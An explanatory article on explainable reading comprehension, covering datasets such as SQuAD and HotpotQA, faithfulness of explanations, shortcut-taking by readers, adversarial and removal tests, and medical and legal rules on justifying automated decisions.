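# Black-box question answering and explainable reading comprehension: why reasons matter, what has been built, and how it is tested

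## What does it mean for a reading system to justify its answer?

In artificial intelligence, reading comprehension means taking a question and one or more passages and returning an answer that the passages support. Researchers call a program that does this a reader. Most readers return only the answer. Research on explainable reading comprehension aims to build readers that also show how they reached it, so that people who depend on the answer can also check the reasoning.

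The question "When was Erik Watts's father born?" can be answered by combining two sentences from Wikipedia, neither of which is enough alone. According to the first, Erik Watts, an American professional wrestler, is the son of Bill Watts, another wrestler. The second, in the article on Bill Watts, gives his birth date as May 5, 1939. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, one that should take two or more facts to answer.

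### The task, from copied answers to retrieved documents

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a segment of the passage the question is about, so a system trained on this dataset only has to find that segment and copy it.

*Towards Interpretable and Reliable Reading Comprehension* (Nishida, Nishida and colleagues, 2021) describes a reader of this sort that uses BERT, a pretrained language model, to turn each word of the input into a list of numbers. A final layer converts each list into two scores, one for that word as the start of the answer and one for it as the end. The reader then copies out the text from the highest-scoring start to the highest-scoring end. For the Watts question, "May" needs the highest start score and "1939" the highest end score.

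Later systems write their answers freely. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined two parts. A retriever compares the question with 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia and picks the few closest. A generator, the pretrained language model BART, then takes in the question with a retrieved passage attached and writes an answer word by word. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

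p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the retrieved passages z. The first factor measures how well a passage matches the question. The second is the probability that the generator writes this answer with that passage in front of it. An answer can win because one passage supports it strongly, or because several support it a little.

The generator also draws on its training. Lewis and colleagues call BART's 400 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, parametric memory because they retain facts from the training text. When given the opening "The Sun" and no retrieved passage, BART completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. Parametric memory can supply answers too. On one standard set of questions, the full system was right in 11.8 percent of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, while a reader that could only copy would have scored zero.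 The researchers note that some of those passages may still have held clues, so the figure may include answers that didn't come from memory alone.

One reason to retrieve is that parametric memory goes out of date. For example, Bill Watts died in November 2026, as WFTV's *‘Cowboy’ Bill Watts, pro wrestler, Mid-South booker, dies at 87* (2026) reported. A model whose training ended before then has no record of his death, but a system that fetches a current page can still answer correctly. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) instead describes a parametric memory trained on the predictions a language model makes with retrieved evidence, so that the knowledge is available later without a search. This reduces cost, but there may be no document to show when somebody asks where the answer came from.

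In the current form of the task, a general language model often does its own searching. In one trace in *SteerSearch* (2026), the model is asked whether Keith Bostic or Jerry Glanville is younger. It searches, finds a page on a software engineer called Keith Bostic and later one on the football player of that name, and writes notes to itself in between. This is still reading comprehension, though nobody has chosen the passage in advance.

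### Why the answer arrives without a reason

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose steps between them people cannot follow. A model can be a black box even if it is openly released and anyone with its file can print every number in it. BART has 400 million of these numbers, called parameters, and T5-11B, one of the models that Lewis and colleagues compared with theirs, has about eleven billion. To answer the Watts question, a model turns the words into numbers, combines them with its parameters through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for each candidate word. The arithmetic contains no line such as "Bill Watts is the father, so find his birth date".

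*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) suggests that functions with millions of interdependent internal values may well be too complex for people to comprehend. If so, people cannot read the reason for an answer directly off the model, as they could with a short list of rules, though tools might still recover something useful from it.

Retrieval makes a question-answering system partly transparent, because a person can inspect the passages given to the generator. But they still can't see how the generator used those passages, or how much of the answer came from its parametric memory instead.

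### Explanation and justification

An explanation describes how the system reached its answer, while a justification is evidence that the answer is right, whether or not the system used that evidence. The two Watts sentences fully justify "May 5, 1939", and they would do so even if the system had picked the date at random.

The distinction between justifying an answer and explaining how a system produced it is much older than neural readers. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, names Swartout's 1983 system XPLAIN as one of the first to make it. The review also warns that justifications can deceive. Telling users that the country's best physicians contributed to a system may win acceptance for its recommendations while revealing nothing about how it produced them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) also separates the two, defining a justification as a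 reason to think a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. *Attentive Explanations* (2016) applies the distinction to systems that answer questions about pictures. A justification for the answer "Skiing" might mention skis and a mountain, while an "introspective" explanation would show the mechanism behind the decision.

The meaning of "justification" varies a little. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), who write about automated decisions affecting people, use it for reasons meant to make a decision acceptable to those who receive it. That covers more than evidence for a birth date, but the distinction is still between how the system decided and why anyone should accept the result.

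Language models answer "why?" as fluently as they answer anything else, so it is easy to mistake their replies for accounts of how they produced their answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that asking a model to explain its answer triggers another run of the same model, which produces more text. A real account of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, parameters or internal values involved in the first run, and nothing in the second run guarantees that.

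*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) accepts roughly this description but rejects the complaint. It argues that people who ask "why?" want a set of reasons that, if true, would make sense of the answer, and that human speakers have no better access to the workings of their own brains. This is a fair point about many everyday uses of "why?", but it amounts to a case for settling for justification. Someone who wants to know whether the reading system will get the next wrestler's father right needs to know whether it used the sentence about Erik's parentage, which a sensible-sounding reason doesn't show.

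### HotpotQA and its supporting facts

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) requires a reader to return its answer along with the supporting facts, which are the sentences that determine the answer. The dataset contains 112,779 questions, including the Watts question. To build it, Yang, Qi and colleagues paired Wikipedia articles in which the opening paragraph of one links to the other. They showed both opening paragraphs to crowdworkers, who had to write a question that needed the two together and then mark the supporting facts.

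In many questions, the reader must first identify a linking person or thing, which Yang and colleagues call the bridge entity. Bill Watts is the bridge in the running example. Of 100 questions they examined by hand, 42 had this chain form. Other questions require comparing two similar things, such as which of two basketball players has played for more teams. The article on Iron Maiden is enough to answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", so Yang and colleagues included yes/no questions such as whether the two bands come from the same country, which requires both articles. Even so, they set aside 18,089 training questions as mostly answerable from a single paragraph.

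HotpotQA has two settings. In the distractor setting, the reader gets ten paragraphs: the two that the question-writer saw and eight that an automatic search picked for their resemblance to the question. In the full-wiki setting, the reader must find evidence among the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The dataset remains in use, and *KGCaRe* (2026) reports tests on 500 of its questions.

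Yang and colleagues proposed testing a model's explainability by comparing the sentences it returns with the ones the workers marked. However, the marks show only which sentences a person needed, and the model may have needed different ones.

### The right two sentences for an answer that came from one

Suppose a reader returns May 5, 1939, together with both Watts sentences. HotpotQA's scoring would give it full marks. But suppose it never used the relation between father and son. It took the question to ask for the birth date of a Watts other than Erik, and copied the date from a sentence that has a birth date next to the name Watts and does not mention Erik. Another part of the same network marked both sentences because both contain the name. If the text instead said that Bill Watts was Erik's uncle and that Erik's father had a different surname, this reader would still return May 5, 1939.

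This reader is invented, but ordinary designs could behave the same way. In what Nishida and colleagues call a one-stage model, a shared network reads the whole passage and outputs the answer and the supporting facts at the same time. The sentences it presents as support may not be the ones it used to reach the answer. For that reason, they use "justify" more strictly than most, only for a reader whose answering part receives nothing but the extracted sentences.

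*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) turns the same worry into a formal condition called disconnected reasoning. For a question with two supporting facts, the test runs the reader twice, deleting a different fact each time, and keeps the answer with the higher confidence score. If that answer is correct, the reader did not have to connect the facts. A second condition is met if the sentences marked as evidence in the two runs together make up the full set of supporting facts, because the reader then did not have to connect the facts to find them. The invented reader would very likely meet both conditions. It relies on a shortcut, a pattern that gives the right answer without the reasoning the question was supposed to require.

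In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. The two Watts sentences are a very plausible explanation, but they misrepresent what the reader did. A person deciding whether to rely on the reader would learn far more from a faithful explanation, "Copied the birth date next to the other Watts", even though it would convince nobody.

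Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable, since an explanation approximates the model and so loses information and will be wrong for some inputs. They want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of demanding a yes or no. That standard is manageable for the Watts question, where a useful account can leave out nearly all of the arithmetic as long as it is right about whether the first sentence mattered.

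### The 2020 survey's classification

*A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020) categorises work in the field from 2015 onwards. The survey is now dated, though its categories have held up better than its list of systems. It predates the general language models that write out their reasoning on request, and most of the systems it covers learned from particular datasets.

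The survey treats an explanation as the answer to a "how" question: how did the model get from the problem to the conclusion? It allows two kinds of answer. A knowledge-based explanation exposes the facts or rules that connect problem and conclusion, which for the Watts question means the two sentences. An operational explanation is a sequence of small operations, written as a program, whose execution produces the answer:

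1. Find the father of Erik Watts. Result: Bill Watts.
2. Find the birth date of the person from step 1. Result: May 5, 1939.

Of the 17 datasets in the survey's main table, 15 support knowledge-based explanations. The two operational ones both date from 2020.

The survey counts both kinds of explanation as exposing the model's internal reasoning, which seems too generous for knowledge-based explanations. As the invented reader shows, a list of facts can connect the question and answer perfectly even if it played no part in producing the answer. The description fits a program better, because running the program produces the date. If a neural reader carries out the steps, though, its reasoning within each step is still hidden.

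Thayaparan and colleagues also divide questions by the reasoning they demand. In an extractive question, the wording of the problem already contains the structure of the solution, and the explanation fills in the missing names and values from the text. The Watts question is extractive. An abstractive question needs general knowledge that the problem never mentions. Their example is "What is an example of a force producing heat?", with the answer "Two sticks getting warm when rubbed together". The explanation takes five facts: a stick is a kind of object; to rub together means to move against; friction is a kind of force; friction occurs when the surfaces of two objects move against each other; and friction raises an object's temperature. (The word has a second use. Lewis and colleagues call an answer abstractive when the system words it freely, so a freely worded reply to the Watts question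 would be abstractive in their sense and extractive in the survey's.)

Explanations of this second sort tend to be long. The survey cites a finding that fully explaining a science question takes six facts on average. Some of these facts only link the question's concrete words to general concepts, such as "a stick is a kind of object", while others state the scientific principle. The more facts a system has to chain together, the greater the risk that it builds a spurious chain and reaches a wrong conclusion.

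Explanations for abstractive questions have to come from outside the passage, because they rely on facts it doesn't contain, such as "friction is a kind of force." Some datasets provide a store of these facts. Others, such as Cos-E and e-SNLI, contain explanations that crowdworkers wrote in their own words, and a model learns from these to generate new ones. Of the approaches in the survey, this is the closest to what language models now do when asked for their reasons. It also closely resembles Jacovi and Goldberg's example of an explanation that is plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful, in which a separate generator, trained on human explanations, writes an account of a decision the model has already made.

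## Why does the reason behind an answer matter in medicine, law and public decisions?

Getting the birth date of Erik Watts's father wrong does little harm, and anyone who doubts the answer can look it up. A wrong answer about a drug leaflet, a contract or a benefit claimant's file can do more harm. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) describes language models as already part of systems that make or inform decisions in health care, legal reasoning and public administration, such as medical triage, bail and benefit assessments.

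The case against letting a black-box reader settle such matters has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For some answers, someone must be able to check them, contest them or take responsibility for them.
2. To do any of these, that person needs a reason that links the evidence to the answer.
3. When a neural reader supplies a reason, nothing guarantees that it is the reader's own.
4. So the reader's answer cannot carry such a decision alone.

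The argument has a gap, because a justification also links the evidence to the answer, and a person can often get one by reading the sentence that states the answer. An answer without evidence is still not enough. But the argument supports the stronger conclusion, that an answer with good evidence is not enough either, only when the person needs to know what actually caused the answer, which depends on what they are trying to do.

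### Which answers need a reason

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that machine learning was developed on low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing online advertisements. A few mistakes do little harm in those tasks, but even one may be too many in a high-stakes decision. The paper gives the example of the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. Anyone with the pollution measurements can recompute the official index, but nobody outside the company could recompute the replacement.

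High-stakes uses do not always require someone to review each answer. A hospital might run a reading system over thousands of patient records every night to look for dangerous drug combinations, and no one could read them all. Someone is still responsible for the system as a whole, but that person may need a different kind of reason than a nurse at a bedside does.

### A dose for a child

Suppose the leaflet for an invented drug contains these three sentences:

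- Adults take 400 mg every eight hours.
- Children aged 6 to 12 take 200 mg every eight hours.
- Patients with kidney disease take half the usual dose.

Suppose a nurse asks a reading comprehension system what dose to give a nine-year-old, and it returns "400 mg". The answer looks plausible because it is a real dose of the right drug from the right leaflet. If the system also displays the source sentence, which is about adults, the nurse can spot the mistake. If it returns "200 mg" with the sentence about children, she can check that the age range includes the patient and go ahead.

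To check a single dose, she needs justification, which the supporting sentence provides. She does not need to know how the reader chose the dose. Even if the reader always copies the last number of milligrams in a leaflet, and got this one right only because this leaflet lists children after adults, the dose is still correct and the sentence still supports it.

The justification has to be complete. If the child has kidney disease, the right dose is 100 mg, and a nurse who sees only the sentence about children will give twice that. Another sentence in the leaflet can override an accurate supporting sentence, so she needs access to the whole leaflet and time to read it. She also has to look at the evidence before she approves the answer, and busy people may not always do that.

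By contrast, the pharmacist who decides whether the hospital should buy the system should care a lot that it copies the last dose in the leaflet. Another manufacturer may list the children's dose first, and the system would then answer a question about children with the adult dose. She could discover the flaw by learning how the system works or by testing it on leaflets with the order reversed. Nurses who checked every answer would catch the error anyway, but hospitals buy such systems partly to reduce checking.

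### A refusal, and the wrong reason for it

Suppose a council gives housing support to people who have lived in the district for two years, and uses a reader to determine from each applicant's file whether they have. For one applicant the reader returns "no", and the council refuses her, citing a three-month gap in her tenancy records. But the reader took its answer from an old address that belongs to someone else with the same surname. The applicant collects rent receipts for the missing months and applies again. The reader returns "no" again, because its answer didn't depend on the gap.

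The council's reason was a reasonable justification, since the gap was real and an official might have refused her because of it. It did not help her, because it was not what caused the refusal. A justification can also hide an unlawful cause. If the reader had responded to her foreign-sounding name, the tenancy records would never have revealed this, and she would have grounds for complaint even if a fair reading of her file also led to a refusal.

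Leonelli calls a decision contestable when the person affected can examine the reasoning that produced it and challenge a specific point in it. Human decision-makers arguably do not meet this standard either, since nobody can verify that a judge's written reasons are what moved the judge. Appeal courts can still work from those reasons because a decision can be overturned if its stated reasons fail. Likewise, a justification would often be enough for the applicant if the council withdrew the refusal whenever its stated ground proved wrong and had an official read the file afresh. She needs the actual cause if the refusal will stand regardless or if the council will only run the reader again. A discrimination complaint often depends on the actual cause, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

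The official who signs the refusal is in a position closer to the nurse's than to the applicant's. To take responsibility for the refusal, he needs grounds he is prepared to defend, and he can get them by reading the file himself. Knowing what caused the reader's answer would not be enough because, as Leonelli notes, a list of the inputs that influenced a prediction does not show whether the prediction follows the rules that should govern the case.

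### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors don't need to understand a system before relying on it. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases, evidence that the drug worked was enough. Doctors have also often relied on theories about mechanisms to choose treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, verified accuracy can matter more than the ability to explain a result. He wants systems to be validated for specific tasks and used only for those tasks.

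This argument is strong against the view that a hospital may never use a system whose workings nobody can follow, but weaker against the demand for a justification. A psychiatrist who prescribes lithium may not know what it does in the brain, but she does know why she prescribed it to this patient. He has a particular diagnosis, and trials have shown that the drug helps people who have it. That reason links evidence to a decision, and a reader that returns only "400 mg" doesn't provide one.

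A validation result can partly make up for a missing reason. If testers find that the system answers 99 percent of dosing questions correctly, that is a reason to trust any one answer, and it may be the only kind available to the hospital that screens records overnight. But at that rate, 10,000 questions would produce about 100 wrong doses, and the test result would not help a nurse tell which ones they were. Showing the sentence behind each answer would expose at least the cruder mistakes, such as an adult dose for a child.

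Validation also covers only the cases that the testers tried. The lithium in a pharmacy is the same substance that was tested in the trial, but a reader must handle leaflets that weren't in its test. The reader that copies the last dose would score perfectly on questions about child patients if every test leaflet listed adults first. London's insistence on specific tasks is a sensible precaution, provided that the hospital defines the task as narrowly as the testers did. Even then, validation doesn't help the refused applicant, who cannot learn from an average score whether the reader misread her file.

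### Models that people can follow from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use interpretable models, whose reasoning they can follow directly, instead of black boxes for high-stakes decisions. She thinks attaching explanations to black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, she expects any separate explanation to be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that was right for every input would be the same as the model.

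She also rejects the common belief that interpretable models have to be less accurate. In one of her criminal justice examples, a few if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used. A defendant could see which rule applied to him and check it against his own record. **The Secrets of Machine Learning** argues that black boxes should be used in high-stakes decisions only where they are absolutely necessary, which it doubts is ever the case, and adds that most people never try to build an interpretable model.

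If Rudin is right, somebody has often chosen to use a system whose reasons cannot be verified. That choice is harder for reading comprehension. The re-arrest rules use a few facts that a clerk has already entered into a table, while a reading comprehension system has to find its facts in ordinary prose, and it confuses the adult dose with the child's at that step. Leonelli objects that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree, and that in many domains the black box is no longer optional.

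That objection is too quick, because a tool can be the best available and still be unacceptable. A council may find that nothing else reads files as well as a language model and still decide not to let it refuse anyone. It could use the model to find the relevant pages and have an official read them. Leonelli's own proposal also moves some way towards Rudin's, because the language model only extracts the facts, and a Bayesian network, a graph of explicit probabilities connecting named factors, does the reasoning. A misread fact could still go unnoticed if it fit the rest of the file.

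Rudin's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that depend on a few recorded facts, as the re-arrest predictions do. When the hard part is understanding the text, her argument gives researchers a good reason to make as much of a reading system as they can easy for people to follow, but it doesn't show that they can do this for the whole system.

### Why attaching an explanation may not help

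An easier option would be to keep the black box and explain its answers afterwards. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, doubt that existing methods can do this well enough to guide the care of an individual patient. They discuss heat maps, which colour the regions of a chest X-ray that most influenced a model's diagnosis. A bright patch does not show whether the diagnosis depended on a sign of pneumonia there or on something irrelevant in the same place. The doctor has to interpret it herself, and she is likely to assume that the diagnosis was based on what she would have looked for.

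The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a tool highlights "Children" and "200 mg" in the leaflet as the words that most influenced the answer. The nurse will probably conclude that the reader matched the dose to the patient's age, but a reader that picked the number for its position could produce the same highlighting. Leonelli adds that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation even when the prediction stays the same. A person who disputes such an explanation is disputing only an approximation of the model, built by a separate procedure.

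Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, a position close to London's. They still think explanations can help developers and auditors look for faults across many cases. The pharmacist might therefore benefit from a tool that the nurse should ignore.

Ghassemi and colleagues criticize explanations meant to show what caused a model's answer. Their criticism does not rule out showing the nurse a sentence as evidence, because she can compare it with the patient in front of her without assuming anything about how the model used it. The applicant is worse off because she needs the actual cause, and they distrust the methods meant to recover it.

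### The American rule on reviewing recommendations

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets that exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January, according to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics.

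Clinical decision support software must meet four criteria to avoid FDA regulation as a medical device. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* gives the fourth: the software's purpose must include enabling a health professional to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they need not rely primarily on those recommendations when treating a patient. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that developers can still sell software that fails this test, but the FDA then regulates it as a device.

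This is mainly a requirement for evidence, with some of the system's general logic. The National Law Review says a developer should explain in plain language the inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limitations, along with context specific to the patient. The law firm Frier Levitt mentions a plain-language description of how the developers built and validated the algorithm. Neither list includes a trace of how the software reached a particular output, although one could read "basis" as whatever actually produced the recommendation. A dosing reader that displayed all the relevant sentences, with this background information, would let the nurse review the dose even if the reader had picked the number by its position.

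Time also matters under the rule, because the FDA holds that professionals may be unable to independently review the basis for software's recommendations when a decision is time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has left open which decisions count as time-critical. The exclusion covers only software for professionals, so a dosing tool for parents would not qualify.

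### The European right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on AI. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 86*. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision.

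The right under Article 86 covers systems used for the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education, law enforcement, essential services and the administration of justice. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they fall under the product-safety laws in Annex I, such as the EU's medical device rules. A patient might therefore have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a decision based on dosing software.

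Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision and of the system's role in it. The council would have to tell the applicant that a reader had assessed her residence and that the council had refused her for failing the two-year rule. It is less clear whether the council would have to find out that the reader had used the wrong address. The word "role" might cover this, but the article does not expressly require anyone to identify what caused the system's output.

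In practice, the right in Article 86 should start to matter on 2 December 2027, although the article belongs to the parts of the Act that began to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III. While the law was still a proposal, the Commission told national delegations that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect while no system legally counted as high-risk, in a presentation that forms part of the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The final text keeps that arrangement.

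Under the amended transitional rules, the Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. If the council installs its reader before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, applicants may have no Article 86 right until 2030.

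### What the Court of Justice requires

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and data-protection law sometimes does. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the leading case, C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing too low. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked what that meant in practice.

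The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company responsible must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

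This rule comes closest of the three to requiring the actual cause. A reason that would have supported the refusal but played no part in it, like the council's gap in the tenancy records, does not describe what the company "actually applied". Leonelli repeats an older complaint that data-protection rights give weak guarantees because they do not require explanations to be faithful to the model. The ruling weakens that complaint, although the Court did not ask anyone to trace the arithmetic inside a model.

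A general description of how neural readers work would probably fall short as well. AlgoSoc quotes an earlier opinion in which an Advocate General, who advises the Court, interpreted the same right as covering both the method of calculation and "the reasons for a certain result". The right concerns automated decisions, so it may not apply to a council whose officials genuinely decide each case. Article 86 could matter more there because it covers decisions people make based on a system's output.

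The Court's suggestion about different data would be practical even for a black-box reader. The council could remove the stray address from the applicant's file and run the reader again. If the answer changed from "no" to "yes", she would know what to correct, even though nobody had followed the calculation.

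## Can a correct answer show that the system read the text?

Since 2017, researchers have tested reading comprehension systems by changing or removing part of the input and checking whether the score changes. Thayaparan and colleagues explain that these tests were necessary because the field had traditionally treated high accuracy on a dataset as evidence that a system had the reasoning skills the dataset was supposed to require.

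Most of these experiments report F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the words of the returned answer overlap with those of the correct one. It is the harmonic mean of the percentage of returned words that are correct and the percentage of correct words that the reader returned. If the correct answer is "from 1986 to 2013" and the reader returns "1986 to 2013", these percentages are 100 and 75, and the F1 is about 86. Exact match, a stricter measure, scores the same answer 0.

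### One added sentence

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. One passage includes the fact that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. A strong model of the time answered "John Elway". After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

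A program produced these sentences by replacing the question's nouns and adjectives with antonyms and its names and numbers with similar ones. It then chose a fake answer of the right type and combined it with the altered question to form a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. Jia and Liang tried up to five versions on each reader and counted the worst result. The average F1 of sixteen published readers fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

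Using the worst result from five added sentences exaggerates the drop in scores. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5 when they were tested the same way, mostly because of ordinary mistakes. When Jia and Liang instead added one sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the sixteen systems still lost about 29.

The systems probably looked for the sentence that most resembled the question. This usually works in an ordinary SQuAD passage, because only one sentence resembles the question, so the ordinary score can't distinguish such matching from careful reading. Real documents often contain their own distractors. In the drug leaflet, the sentences about adults and children have nearly the same wording but give different doses.

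### Answers without the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, removed more information. They trained models on datasets in which they had either shuffled the questions among the passages or replaced each passage with random words that still included the possible answers. The table shows some of their results, as F1 for SQuAD and percentage correct for the other datasets.

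| Dataset | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news stories | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's books, missing verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

In the children's-book task, a system sees twenty sentences from a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, the system did slightly better without the twenty sentences. In Who-did-What, a system supplies a person's name missing from a news story, and Kaushik and Lipton suspect that their systems memorised facts about particular people. The CNN dataset prevents this by replacing every name with a code, which may be why scores on it fell much further without the text.

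Exams for people can have the same weakness. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) uses the term "zero comprehension" for questions that a candidate can answer from world knowledge without reading or hearing the passage.

SQuAD did well on the removal test, even though models trained on it did badly when Jia and Liang added sentences to the passages. A model that picks the sentence most like the question needs both the question and the passage, so it fails when either is missing, but it doesn't have to read that sentence carefully. A dataset can therefore pass the removal test even if its questions don't require careful reading.

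Failing the test is not conclusive either. Kaushik and Lipton trained readers to answer without the passage, so a high score shows that the answer can be found without reading, but not that a reader given the passage would find it that way.

### Two-step questions with one-step answers

HotpotQA's questions were meant to need two paragraphs, so matching a single sentence should not have been enough to answer them. Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* with a model that cannot combine paragraphs. It runs BERT separately on each of a question's ten paragraphs, producing a candidate answer and a score for how likely the paragraph is to contain no answer. It then returns the candidate from the paragraph with the lowest score. This model reached 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system then on the public leaderboard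 for the ten-paragraph setting.

One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was created to protect. The reader is meant to learn from a paragraph on the reserve that the animal is the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee", in a paragraph on the bonobo. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can find the answer without reading about the reserve.

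Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand and found that 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 could be answered from one paragraph because the distracting paragraphs contained no other answer of the right kind. In 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer, and in 8, a single sentence contained everything needed. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers. Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph, and where both facts were needed, the single-paragraph reader did little better than chance.

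People can take these shortcuts too. Graduate students scored 87.4 F1 on 200 bridge questions when given all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without one of the two paragraphs that were supposed to be necessary. Skipping a step is therefore not always a sign of poor reading, since some questions can be answered without it.

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) reports a similar result with sentences. A model that scored each sentence separately chose one containing the answer in 57.2 percent of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4 percent for random choice. Chen and Durrett caution that finding the right sentence is easier than answering, since one sentence can contain several plausible answers. They also turned HotpotQA into a multiple-choice test with ten options, where a model that was not given the passage got 68.0 percent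 right. Two models that were given the passage and trained on the same format got 68.8 and 70.0 percent.

Later dataset builders used single-hop readers to check their own questions. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) reports that a single-hop BERT scored 8.7 F1 lower on its new dataset than on HotpotQA, and takes this as evidence that many of the new questions need several steps. But a multi-hop reader also did worse on the new dataset, so some of the drop may be due only to harder questions.

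### Closing the shortcut

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tried to repair the questions. One question asks what the football federation IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. Only one document mentions such a vote, so a reader can find "World's Best Goalkeeper" without knowing who the father is. Jiang and Bansal found such shortcuts in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

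To remove them, they added decoys. A decoy is a copy of the document containing the answer, but with the title and answer changed, for example to "World's Best Defender". The original answer stays correct because the decoy is about someone else. With decoys in the input, a standard reader's exact match fell from 42.3 to 26.7 percent. A version also trained to mark the supporting facts fell less, from 43.1 to 34.0 percent. After training on decoys, that version scored 45.1 percent without decoys in the input and 44.7 percent with them.

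Jiang and Bansal count this as an improvement, but a result from Min and colleagues gives reason to doubt it. Min and colleagues also replaced HotpotQA's distracting paragraphs with harder ones, and their single-paragraph reader fell from 67.1 to 46.8 F1. After training on the harder paragraphs, it recovered to 60.1, although it still could not combine two paragraphs. A reader can evidently recover by learning what the new distractors look like. Jiang and Bansal guarded against one such cue, the decoys' unfamiliar titles, but it is hard to rule out cues that nobody has thought of.

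### Asking for each step separately

A more direct approach is to ask the system for the intermediate step. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?*, used a program to split HotpotQA questions in two, and people checked and corrected 1,000 of the results. One original question was in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. One system correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film that was, it named *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

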